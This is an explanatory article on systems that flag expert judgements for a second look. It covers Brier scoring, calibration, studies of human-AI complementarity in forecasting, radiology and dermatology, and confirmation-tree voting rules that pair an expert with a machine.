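# Systems that flag uncertain expert judgements for review, and whether AI second opinions improve forecasts

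## What a flagging system does and how forecasts are scored

A flagging system is a form of decision support that checks the judgements human experts make in their ordinary work and flags some of them for a second look. The expert may be a radiologist reading a mammogram, a planner estimating next month's sales, or an analyst estimating the probability of an election outcome. The system usually decides what to flag by comparing the expert's judgement with a machine's answer, which can come from anything from a simple formula to a large language model (a program trained on text, of the kind behind today's chatbots). Designers hope that a second opinion will catch errors the expert would otherwise miss, but it can also lead the expert to abandon a correct answer. Much of the research in this field consists of counting both kinds of change.

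### One forecast from start to finish

Suppose an analyst has to forecast whether a central bank will cut interest rates before the end of June. She reads the evidence and answers 80%. This is her stated confidence, the chance she gives of a cut. A machine takes the same question and produces 45%. The two judgements are independent because neither source has seen the other's number. A rule then flags the forecast if the numbers are more than 25 points apart, as they are here, with a gap of 35 points. If the machine had produced 70%, the analyst's forecast would have gone through without a flag. After the flag, she reconsiders the question with the machine's figure in view, and she may keep her 80%, revise it to something like 60%, or replace it with the machine's 45%.

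The order of these steps matters. An analyst who sees 45% on the screen before forming her own view may well answer 60%. The gap would then be only 15 points, too small to raise a flag, even though her forecast would have differed much more if she had made it first.

The rule that raises a flag is called the trigger, and there are three kinds. The simplest is low stated confidence. The expert rates their confidence in each answer, and any answer rated below a threshold goes back for review. This requires no machine forecast before the review begins. The second trigger, used in the example, is disagreement with the machine, which requires a machine answer to every question. The third is a predicted error. A model estimates how likely the expert is to be wrong on a case, based on a record of past mistakes or signs in the work itself, and it can raise a flag without giving its own answer. None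 of the three catches every mistake. A confidence threshold misses mistakes in answers the expert is confident about, and a disagreement rule misses mistakes that the expert and the machine share.

Once an answer is flagged, the same expert can reconsider it, as the analyst did. A second expert can decide instead, often as a tie-breaker between the first expert and the machine. Or the system can adopt the machine's answer, which automates the flagged cases. The choice affects both the cost and what the results show. If a second expert settles the case, some or all of the gain may come from that expert's judgement rather than from the machine.

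### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Two properties of an expert's probabilities affect whether flags will work. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that forecasts of 70% come true about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. An expert can have one without the other. If she gets 75 of 100 answers right and states 75% confidence every time, she is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings can't be used to pick out the 25 answers to recheck because they are all the same. A colleague with the same hit rate who states 95% on each right answer and 85% on each wrong one is badly overconfident, yet flagging everything below 90% would catch all his mistakes.

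Calibration is also the easier of the two to fix afterwards, because a fixed formula can stretch or shrink a forecaster's probabilities but can't change their order.

The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For *n* forecasts with probabilities *p* and outcomes *o*, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is

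$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's expected score is lowest when she states the probability she believes. If she believes that an event has probability *q* and states *p*, her expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on her forecast, and it is zero only when *p* = *q*. If she believes the probability is 0.8, her expected score is 0.16 if she states 0.8 and 0.20 if she states either 0.6 or 1.0.

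When the analyst lowers her forecast of a cut from 80% to 60%, her score improves by 0.28 if the bank leaves rates alone (from 0.64 to 0.36) and worsens by 0.12 if it cuts them (from 0.04 to 0.16). The revision improves her score on average only if the true chance of a cut is below 70%. One outcome cannot show whether she was right to revise, so evaluations need many forecasts.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system that the investment firm Bridgewater built on language models, and compares it with people on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark. The median forecast in a survey of the general public had a Brier score of 0.145. The median among superforecasters, people selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts, scored 0.111, and the AI system scored 0.108, a difference too small to be statistically meaningful. Brier scores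 are comparable only on the same set of questions. On a subset of 76 questions drawn from prediction markets, the superforecasters scored 0.074 because those questions were easier.

Bridgewater's system also includes a small, fully automated flagging system. The model forecasts each question in ten independent runs. A supervising model then identifies where the forecasts disagree, searches the news again to resolve those disagreements, and proposes a revised forecast with a confidence rating. Only high-confidence revisions replace the plain average of the ten. This procedure scored 0.1125, against 0.1140 for the average alone. A supervisor that reread the ten forecasts without a new search scored 0.1168, which is worse than the plain average. The differences are small, but it is plausible that human reviewers, too, improve forecasts more when they bring in new evidence.

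### Better than the expert, or better than both

A claim that AI "helped" can refer to either of two comparisons. Improvement over the human means that the expert with AI does better than the expert alone. Complementarity means that the expert with AI does better than both the expert alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call these human augmentation and human-AI synergy, and cite an experiment that found the first without the second. Participants had to identify fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. Seeing the prediction raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but using the AI alone would have given the most accurate answers.

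The same researchers ran a bird identification task with the same interface, the same participant pool and an AI with the same 73% accuracy. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so the combination beat both people alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. Their pooled analysis of 106 experiments fits this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis. The contrast between the two tasks shows why a claim of complementarity should specify the conditions it applies to. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as a yes-or-no property of one interaction, relative to a given task, dataset and protocol.

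Whether an expert using AI should be compared with the expert alone or the AI alone depends on whether the AI could act without a human. Where law or safety rules that out, Vaccaro and colleagues accept that improving on the human alone is a reasonable goal. Where the AI could act alone, if the expert with AI scores below it, involving the expert adds expense and reduces accuracy.

The loss comes from two errors: over-reliance, which is accepting machine advice that is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting machine advice that is right. Each hotel review is either fake or genuine, so anyone who rejects a wrong prediction gets the right answer. For accuracy to fall from the AI's 73% to 69%, participants must have rejected correct predictions more often than wrong ones, by about four reviews in every hundred. Over-reliance was surely present as well, but it cannot explain a score below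 the AI's own, because a person who accepted every prediction would have scored exactly 73%.

### Meehl and the clinicians

The suspicion that experts make a good formula's predictions worse goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Meehl asked whether informal expert judgement or a rule based on past frequencies predicts better when both have the same data and only a few outcomes are possible. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes the oldest study he found, from 1928, in which the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 background factors favoured parole success for each of 3,000 Illinois offenders. Prison psychiatrists predicted success slightly better than this tally but failure much worse, and they left a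 sizeable share of cases undecided. By 1954 there were about 20 such comparisons, and the statistical method had equalled or beaten the clinicians in every one. Of 136 studies that Grove and Meehl counted later, 64 favoured the formula, 64 came out about even and 8 favoured the clinician, even though the clinicians often had extra information. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that even rules that give every predictor equal weight beat clinical intuition.

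*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) reports that in the few settings where experts had been able to see the formula's answer and adjust it, the adjusted predictions did worse than the formula alone. This result is more awkward for flagging systems. Meehl never denied that an expert may know something the formula leaves out, such as that a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays has just broken a leg. But he wanted evidence that experts can tell real exceptions from imagined ones, which is discrimination in the sense above. If a clinician protested "This time I'm surer", he proposed checking how often such clinicians turn out to be right. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) adds that the contest favours the formula almost by construction, because both sides are scored on averages over fixed, machine-readable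 data, and statistical rules exploit past averages. Experts can contribute more outside those conditions. The 1993 paper itself cites a business study by Blattberg and Hoch, who recommended "50% model and 50% manager" in a setting where the managers had information that the models lacked.

### Why different errors matter

A less accurate source can still improve a more accurate one if they go wrong on different cases. For example, if the analyst is 20 points too high on a question and the machine is 20 points too low, their average is exactly right. For two unbiased sources with errors of equal size, the mean squared error of their average is (1 + *ρ*)/2 times that of either source, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. Averaging therefore halves the mean squared error when the errors are uncorrelated, reduces it by 20% when the correlation is 0.6, and doesn't reduce it when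 the errors are perfectly correlated.

Alur and colleagues found an example of this in a real-money prediction market. On 1,610 questions from the market, their system was less accurate than the market price, scoring 0.126 against 0.111 (lower is better). A weighted mixture that gave the system about a third of the weight scored 0.106, beating both. Mixing did not help on the 76 market questions from ForecastBench, where the system scored 0.075 against the market's 0.097 and adding the market price made the system's score slightly worse.

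When answers are simply right or wrong, they cannot be averaged, so someone has to choose between them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a test on AI safety items in which committees of three people reached 62.5% accuracy and an AI model reached 65.3%. Each was right on some items that the other got wrong, so a perfect chooser, who always picked the right answer when either gave it, would have scored more than ten points above either alone. Such a chooser would score 78 to 79% with one human answer and one model answer, against 75% with answers from two different AI models, whose errors overlapped more (a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between human and model). These scores are upper limits, since no real chooser is perfect. Human and model were both wrong on roughly a fifth of the items, and a system that flags disagreements would miss any item on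 which they gave the same wrong answer.

An expert and an algorithm can do better together than either does alone, even if their errors are not independent. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of case. The expert errs on 20% of the easy kind and 40% of the hard kind, and the algorithm on 5% and 50%. Both do worse on hard cases, and the algorithm is slightly better overall, with 27.5% errors against 30%. Sending easy cases to the algorithm and hard ones to the expert lowers the error rate to 22.5%. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove more generally that such a gain is possible even when human and algorithm struggle with the same kinds of case, if one's error rate varies sufficiently more between kinds than the other's. To get this gain, somebody has to recognise which kind each case is.

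A further difficulty is that users seldom know how good the machine is on their own problem. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out what this ignorance costs. If the user knew exactly how the machine's forecasts relate to the truth, any information in them beyond her own would be worth using. Without that knowledge she needs a rule that is safe across every possibility she takes seriously. Let *δ* be the weakest link between machine forecast and truth that she considers possible (a covariance), and *γ* the largest amount of error she thinks she and the machine might share. In their basic model a rule that is guaranteed to improve on the human exists only if

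$$\gamma < \delta \times \frac{\text{noise variance in the human's forecasts}}{\text{total variance in the human's forecasts}}$$

If a quarter of the variation in her forecasts is noise, the shared error has to stay below a quarter of *δ*. A more accurate expert has a smaller fraction of noise, so she can tolerate less shared error before the safe course is to ignore the machine. Negatively correlated errors always satisfy the condition, as long as the machine is informative at all.

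In practice, human and AI errors tend to be positively correlated. Byun and Wilder found this when they compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, both on ForecastBench and on 43 social science survey experiments. They then tried prompts meant to make the model think differently from people. Of the twelve combinations of prompt and task, only an instruction to reason as a contrarian about the survey experiments made the correlation negative. It made the model's own forecasts less accurate but slightly improved the forecasts that combined them with the human ones.

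## Low confidence as the signal for a second opinion

Low stated confidence is the easiest trigger to use, because experts supply it themselves. Sending their doubtful answers to a machine or another person works if experts are wrong more often when they feel unsure and the second source does better than they do on those cases.

### When the threshold rule pays

Suppose an expert makes 1,000 yes-or-no judgements. She is sure of 700 and gets 90% of them right. She is unsure of the other 300 and gets 60% of them right, for a total of 630 + 180 = 810 correct answers. A machine is right on 75% of the 300 unsure cases. If the system uses the machine's answers for those cases, it gets 225 right instead of 180, and the total rises by 45 to 855.

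The net gain of 45 reflects both corrections and new errors. If the machine is equally likely to be right whether or not she is, then among the cases she was unsure of, it corrects 90 of her 120 errors and overturns 45 of her 180 correct answers. The rule never flags her other 70 errors, because she was sure of those answers. They make up nearly half of the 145 errors that remain.

In general, when the system adopts the second source's answer,

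$$\text{gain} = n_{\text{flagged}} \times (a_{\text{second}} - a_{\text{expert}})$$

where both accuracies *a* refer to the flagged cases only. The machine's overall accuracy can therefore mislead. A machine that is right on 75% of all 1,000 cases is worse than the expert overall, yet it still adds 45 correct answers on the cases she is unsure of. A machine that is right on 85% of all cases but on only 55% of her unsure ones would cost her 15. That is a real risk when people and machines find the same cases hard, and Byun and Wilder found that their errors do tend to go together.

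The formula also shows where to set the threshold. Raising it flags more cases on which the expert is usually right, so it improves overall accuracy only while the second source is more accurate than she is on the newly flagged cases. If the machine were right on 75% of the 700 cases she was sure of, flagging those as well would lose 105 correct answers.

Adopting the machine's answers when she is unsure helps only if she is less accurate on those cases than she is overall. If her doubts were unrelated to her accuracy, she would be right on 81% of the 300 unsure cases, as she is overall, and switching to the machine's answers would result in 18 fewer correct answers.

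### Whether confidence tracks accuracy

The example assumes a fairly strong correlation, 0.35, between being sure and being right across the 1,000 judgements. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, found a weaker one. Eleven consultant radiologists judged brain scans and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Working alone, they gave an average rating of 7.1 when they were right and 6.4 when they were wrong. The correlation between confidence and correctness averaged 0.17 across the radiologists and an AI model that read the same scans. If the expert in the example had that correlation, with the same overall accuracy and the same 300 unsure cases, she would be right on about 71% of those cases, and the machine would add about 12 correct answers instead of 45.

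A confidence threshold for second opinions needs each expert's ratings to drop on the cases that expert gets wrong. Many published correlations instead measure whether more confident people are more accurate, which could help a hospital decide whose work to check. *Periodontal precision*, a study of dentists and dental students in Asia, found a moderate correlation of 0.36 between each person's average confidence and average accuracy in classifying gum disease. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with hospital residents, found almost no correlation, with average confidence accounting for 3% of the variation in average accuracy.

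The residents' requests for help come closer to that test. They wanted to consult extra resources on 59% of the cases they diagnosed correctly and 68% of those they got wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they rated the cases they got wrong as clearly more complex and put more effort into them. They seem to have sensed the difficulty without becoming much more likely to want help, so difficulty ratings might be a better trigger for a second opinion than requests for help.

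Experts can also feel equally sure of easy and hard cases. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, participants diagnosed seven cases and rated their confidence out of 10. The average rating for each case stayed between 6.1 and 7.2, while the share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 70%. The case that only 35% got right had an average rating of 6.3, higher than a case that 54% got right, so a system that flagged cases by low average confidence would have flagged the easier of the two first.

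Even when confidence helps predict accuracy, experts make many errors with too much confidence for any practical threshold to flag. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a European study of facial melanoma, found that accuracy tended to rise with confidence, but high-confidence assessments were still right only 76% to 80% of the time, with little variation between groups of participants. The expert in the worked example is right on 90% of the cases she is sure of, so the example probably understates how many confident errors such a system would fail to flag.

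### Teaching people to rate their own confidence

If people's ratings are poor, training may improve them. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried three methods on a task in which people see eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, and predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. They measured the result by expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a researcher sorts the predictions into *M* groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

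$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of predictions in a group and *N* the total. Zero is a perfect score.

In the experiment, 241 participants worked without AI. One group had to explain why each answer might be wrong before rating their confidence. Another bet coins on each answer. A third first did 20 practice questions, with the correct answer after each one and a summary of how their confidence compared with their accuracy. Explaining why an answer might be wrong and practising with feedback both reduced calibration error compared with an untrained group, but betting did not. Participants found the explanations the most demanding. The untrained group had the worst calibration, yet rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the two groups that improved rated theirs.

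Ma and colleagues then gave 117 people an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time. Those who had practised with feedback showed less under-reliance on the AI but no less over-reliance, and their final answers were more accurate than the AI's alone. Most of the benefit seems to have come before they saw the advice, because their first answers were already right 78% of the time and seeing the AI's answers produced no significant further gain. Practising on twenty extra questions with the answers supplied would also teach people about the task, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the benefit came from better self-knowledge and how much from better knowledge of incomes.

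The share of confident answers that were wrong matters more for a flagging system, and it trended downward but did not fall significantly in either experiment. Calibration error can fall without any improvement in discrimination (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones), which a flagging threshold depends on. Feedback of this kind also requires cases with known answers, which are easier for a screening clinic to collect than for someone forecasting wars.

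### How advice changes the signal

An expert's confidence also affects whether they accept a second opinion after a flag. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 master's students solve visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. The students answered and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. In the 206 cases where the two answers differed, each extra point of confidence cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by about 42% (an odds ratio of 0.58, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.75). For someone with an 80% chance of switching, or odds of 4 to 1, a cut of that size lowers the chance to about 70%. Students switched in 82% of cases at the lowest confidence and 36% at the highest.

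The analysis was exploratory and the sample was small. If the pattern holds generally, a confidence threshold sends advice to the people most willing to take it. It doesn't flag confident errors, and if another rule did, the expert would probably reject the correction. Cohen and colleagues point out that people who resist advice are not necessarily well calibrated. Students whose first answer differed from the AI's correct one still gave a wrong final answer 38% of the time, even after seeing an explanation of the AI's answer.

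If people see the AI's answer before they state their confidence, low confidence can stop working as a signal. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions and the model so that the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a later experiment, where the advice appeared on the screen automatically, the rate fell from 35% to 1%. Another experiment also asked for confidence, which averaged 30 without the AI and 76 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

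Paying for correct answers and charging for wrong ones made people consult the AI less and get more answers right, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. The conditions were deliberately unfavourable, and several stronger models answered most of the questions correctly, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about AI advice in general. The loss of the low-confidence signal does carry over. People almost stopped saying "I don't know", the plainest way to flag low confidence, in the cases where they most needed to say it.

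Asking for confidence first on each case avoids this, though perhaps not completely. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, gave 270 people the same income task as Ma and colleagues, in three rounds of 40 questions. Participants worked alone in the first and last rounds. In the middle round, they gave an answer and a confidence rating before seeing an AI's answer to each question. The AI was right 80% of the time and stated an average confidence of 80%. Participants' confidence ratings moved towards the AI's level, even though they gave each rating before seeing the AI's answer to that question. Their accuracy did not change. The shift in confidence partly persisted into the last round.

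Most participants started out overconfident but less confident than the AI, so their calibration got worse as their confidence moved towards the AI's. In the first round, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this link was not detectable in later rounds. Immediate feedback on each answer reduced the shift towards the AI's confidence. Since every participant worked with the AI in the middle round, growing familiarity with the task may explain some of the rise in confidence.

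In one version of the middle round, Li and colleagues also tested a rule that took as final the answer, human or AI, with the higher stated confidence. Joint accuracy was lower for people with larger calibration errors (a correlation of −0.43). An organisation using such a rule should therefore recheck its experts' confidence ratings after they have worked with the AI for a while, because a threshold set beforehand may no longer fit.

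### Radiologists and a model with each other's support

Advice from a more accurate machine can instead make confidence more informative. In the brain tumour study, Ruffle and colleagues asked radiologists to predict, from scans taken before an injection of contrast dye, whether a tumour would light up on a scan taken afterwards. This is hard even for specialists. Each radiologist read 100 cases alone and then, within the same week, read them again with the model's prediction in view.

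| | Balanced accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 0.698 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Radiologists with the model | 0.743 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| Model alone | 0.824 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Model with radiologists | 0.841 | 8.4 | 6.7 |

Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on tumours that light up and those that do not, so random guessing scores about 0.5. The radiologists were more accurate with the model's help, and the gap between their confidence when right and when wrong doubled. Each extra point of confidence went with a rise in accuracy of 5 percentage points without the model and 10.5 with it. Perfect calibration on a ten-point scale would give a rise of 10.

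The model can't be credited with all of this, because the radiologists had already seen each case once by the second reading. The unaided reading always came first, to keep them from remembering the model's answers. Their new ratings presumably also reflected whether the model agreed with them, and a system can flag disagreement for review without asking anyone about confidence. This may explain why the result differs from the film experiments. The quality of advice affects how informative people's stated confidence is after they see it. Their confidence became more informative with a model that was usually right, and badly misleading with one that was nearly always wrong.

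The model's confidence was at the maximum on every error it made, so flagging answers with lower confidence could have caught only correct ones. Ruffle and colleagues then combined the model's output with the radiologists' answers and confidence ratings, using a formula whose settings they chose on one part of the data and tested on another. The combined answers had much lower confidence when they were wrong.

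The study shows that combining radiologists with the model improves accuracy over radiologists alone, but it gives only weak evidence that the combination beats the model alone. Radiologists who saw the model's prediction still scored well below the model. The formula that added their judgements to the model's scored slightly above it, 0.841 against 0.824, but the uncertainty intervals overlap almost entirely. For accuracy on this task, using the radiologists' doubts to adjust the model's answer looks more promising than showing radiologists the model's prediction and letting them decide.

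### Predicting doubtful cases from the case itself

A system can also estimate from the case itself whether experts are likely to get it wrong, without asking them how confident they are. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, using photographs of the retina that doctors grade from 1 to 5 for eye damage caused by diabetes. A grade of 3 or above means that the patient needs a specialist. The doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed one on more than 20% of the images.

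Their training data included images that more than one doctor had graded. For each of these they computed a disagreement score, the chance that two grades drawn at random from those given (with replacement) would differ:

$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k^2$$

where *p* with subscript *k* is the share of doctors who gave grade *k*. If all agree, the score is 0. If two doctors say 2 and one says 3, it is 1 − (4/9 + 1/9), or about 0.44. They then trained a neural network to predict from the image alone whether the score would be high or low.

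The obvious alternative is to train a network to predict the grades and then compute the disagreement from its predicted spread. Raghu and colleagues prove that this overestimates disagreement when doctors have information that the image lacks. Suppose that two patients have identical-looking images but different medical histories, and that all the doctors give the first patient grade 1 and the second grade 3. Nobody disagrees about either patient. A network that sees only the image predicts a 50% chance of each grade, which gives a disagreement score of 0.5, whereas a network trained on the disagreement scores themselves learns the correct answer of 0. In symbols, for an image *x*,

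$$\mathbb{E}[\,U(p)\mid x\,] \;\le\; U(\,\mathbb{E}[\,p\mid x\,]\,)$$

The direct method estimates the left side, and the indirect method, which goes through grades, produces the right side. The two sides differ most where the missing information matters most to the doctors' grades, so the indirect method also ranks cases in the wrong order.

In practice, the direct method had a consistent but modest advantage. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 78.1%, compared with 76.6% for the best version of the alternative. AUC is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen high-disagreement image a higher score than a randomly chosen low-disagreement one, so guessing would give 50%.

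A harder test used a small set of images, each with many individual grades, typically more than ten, and a consensus grade that three doctors had reached by discussion. The network had to identify images on which most individual doctors differed from the consensus. The direct method reached 81.0% and the best alternative 79.0%. Both methods also ranked the images by how far individual grades tended to fall from the consensus. The direct method's ranking was about as accurate as one based on the grades of five doctors, while the alternative's was comparable to one based on about four.

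This trigger can run before any doctor has looked at the image, and an AI can't distort it by influencing a doctor's confidence. But it estimates how much doctors are likely to disagree about a case, not whether the particular doctor on duty is wrong. A network trained on disagreement will also tend to miss images on which doctors all make the same mistake. The study also didn't send any images for a second opinion, so it didn't measure how many mistakes would be corrected. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, which compared rules for consulting a second pathologist about skin samples, suggests that second opinions alone leave much disagreement. Any two single readings of a sample agreed 55% of the time on average, compared with 64% for readings that included second opinions.

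After a system flags a case for a second opinion, it has to choose which expert to ask. De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski (2022), in *Doubting AI Predictions*, propose asking the expert most likely to disagree with the algorithm, so that the decision-maker hears the best available objection. They tried two ways of finding that expert. The first trains a separate model on each expert's past judgements and picks the expert whose predicted answer is furthest from the algorithm's. The second uses an algorithm trained on all the experts' judgements together, calculates how its answer would change if each expert's past judgements counted slightly more, and picks the expert whose judgements would move it most towards the opposite answer.

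They tested both on 98 images of the cervix that six physicians had each rated for quality. On the two-thirds of images where the physicians were not unanimous, the physician chosen by the influence method actually disagreed with the algorithm in 72% of cases, compared with 64% for the separate models. The gap was widest when the algorithm's answer was negative, at 69% against 50%. The influence method also spread its requests more evenly over the six physicians, which matters if they are busy.

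De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test whether consulting these people improves decisions, and it may not. On a yes-or-no question, a dissenter is right exactly when the algorithm is wrong. If the algorithm is right in 80% of cases, a method that always found a dissenter would supply a wrong second opinion in 80% of them, and the decision-maker would still have to tell the good objections from the bad.

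## Sending disagreements between expert and machine to a second expert

A system can give a second expert the deciding vote instead of asking the decision-maker to weigh that expert's objections. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study a simple way to do this for yes-or-no questions. An expert and a machine judge the same case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second expert judges the case and that answer is final. *Confirmation trees* (2023) presented an earlier version of the idea.

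A case goes to a second expert when the first expert and the machine disagree, so nobody has to state their confidence. This rule can catch errors that the first expert feels sure about, unless the machine makes the same errors. At least one human has backed every final answer, which matters where the law or professional rules forbid a machine to decide alone.

The procedure amounts to a majority vote among two humans and a machine, in which the second human votes only if the first human and the machine disagree.

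### Accuracy and cost

Let *p* with subscript *H* be the chance that a human is right and *p* with subscript *M* the chance that the machine is right. Assume for now that both humans are equally accurate and that all three judgements are independent. The tree reaches the right answer in three ways: the first expert and the machine are both right, the expert is right and the tie-breaker confirms it, or the machine is right and the tie-breaker confirms that. Adding the three probabilities gives

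$$\text{accuracy} = p_H p_M + p_H^2(1-p_M) + p_H(1-p_H)p_M$$

The first expert always judges the case, and the tie-breaker does so only after a disagreement, so the expected number of humans per case is

$$\text{humans} = 1 + p_H(1-p_M) + (1-p_H)p_M$$

Suppose that each expert is right 70% of the time and the machine 75%, that their errors are independent, and that a second expert decides the cases where the first expert and the machine disagree. The first expert and the machine are both right in 52.5% of cases. They disagree in 40%, and the second expert decides 70% of those correctly, which brings the total accuracy to 80.5%. The average case takes 1.4 expert judgements. A majority vote among three experts, with the third voting only if the first two disagree, is right 78.4% of the time and takes 2.42 judgements. Sending disagreements with the machine to a second expert is therefore slightly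 more accurate and uses 42% fewer expert judgements. Compared with a single expert, it gains 10.5 percentage points of accuracy but takes 40% more judgements.

Subtracting one accuracy formula from the other shows where the advantage over the human majority comes from:

$$\text{tree} - \text{majority} = 2p_H(1-p_H)(p_M - p_H)$$

If errors are independent, sending disagreements between an expert and a machine to a second expert is more accurate than using three experts exactly when the machine is more accurate than one expert. If the machine and an expert are equally accurate, this method only saves labour.

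It is harder for the tree to beat the machine alone. The final answer differs from the machine's only when both humans disagree with it. Two independent humans who are each right 70% of the time are right in 84.5% of the cases where they agree (0.49 out of 0.58). Letting them overrule the machine therefore raises accuracy if the machine is right less than 84.5% of the time and lowers it if the machine is more accurate than that. For example, with a machine that is right 90% of the time, the tree is right 86.8% of the time.

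### Shared errors

Independence is a generous assumption, since some cases are hard for everybody. Berger and colleagues measure dependence with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two judges agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracies:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa is 0 if two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. In the model, the machine and the tie-breaker each copy the first expert's answer with some probability and otherwise judge independently. Raising the copying probability raises kappa without changing each judge's overall accuracy.

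The table applies this model to the same example, with humans who are right 70% of the time and a machine that is right 75% of the time. Kappa is the same between the first expert and the machine as between the two humans.

| Kappa | Tree | Three-human majority | Machine alone | Humans per case in the tree | Expert and machine both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.805 | 0.784 | 0.750 | 1.40 | 7.5% |
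| 0.3 | 0.757 | 0.741 | 0.750 | 1.28 | 13.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.723 | 0.713 | 0.750 | 1.16 | 19.5% |

At a kappa of 0.3, the tree loses nearly all of its advantage over the machine, and at 0.6 the machine does better alone. The tree also flags fewer cases as the errors become more alike. An organisation that tracked only its disagreement rate could mistake this for an improvement, even though more wrong answers are passing without review.

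If two colleagues trained in the same way make the same mistakes, the second adds little, and even a mediocre machine may help more. Suppose that each human is right 70% of the time, and that kappa is 0.6 between the humans and 0 between human and machine. With a machine that is right only 65% of the time, the tree has an accuracy of 0.725, against 0.713 for three humans.

### Six datasets, two of them geopolitical forecasts

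Berger and colleagues tested the tree on published data in which many people and a machine had judged the same cases. For each case, they took every ordered pair of people, placed the machine's answer between theirs, and recorded the decision the tree would have produced. They did the same for the majority vote, using groups of three people.

| Task | Cases | People | Gain over a three-human majority (percentage points) |
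|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images from a dermatoscope | 100 | 157 dermatologists | 10.4 |
| Skin cancer, images from other cameras | 100 | 145 dermatologists | 8.5 |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 online workers | 7.9 |
| Criminal rearrest | 1,000 | 400 online workers | 2.3 |
| Forecasts from a US intelligence tournament | 52 | 111 online workers | 10.4 |
| Forecasts from ForecastBench | 422 | 500 members of the public | 4.5 |

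The tree needed between 28% and 44% fewer human judgements than the majority vote. It also beat majority votes of up to 15 people in all six datasets, which suggests that the machine added something that more people of the same kind could not.

Yet in all six datasets the tree was less accurate than the machine alone, even for criminal rearrest, where the machine was only slightly better than the people. Humans agreed with each other and with the machine more often than their accuracies alone would explain. When Berger and colleagues put the measured accuracies and kappas into their model, it correctly predicted that the tree would be more accurate than three humans but less accurate than the machine in every dataset. On this evidence, an organisation that is free to let the machine decide would lose accuracy by adding the humans.

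Each machine gives a probability, so someone has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as a "yes". The main results use the cut-off that worked best for the tree, which could have overstated its performance, but the differences stayed about the same when the researchers chose the cut-off on some cases and tested it on others. The cut-off also affects which mistakes the tree tends to make. If it is so low that the machine always answers "yes", a case ends as a "no" only when both humans choose "no". A cancer clinic might want something close to that. With a cut-off so high that the machine always answers "no", both humans have to answer "yes", which might suit an investor who fears bad purchases more than missed ones.

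The forecasters were online workers and members of the public, so the results don't show how well the tree would work for professional analysts. The machine in the ForecastBench data was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model that newer systems have since overtaken. With a better machine, the tree would probably beat human majorities by more but also fall further behind the machine itself.

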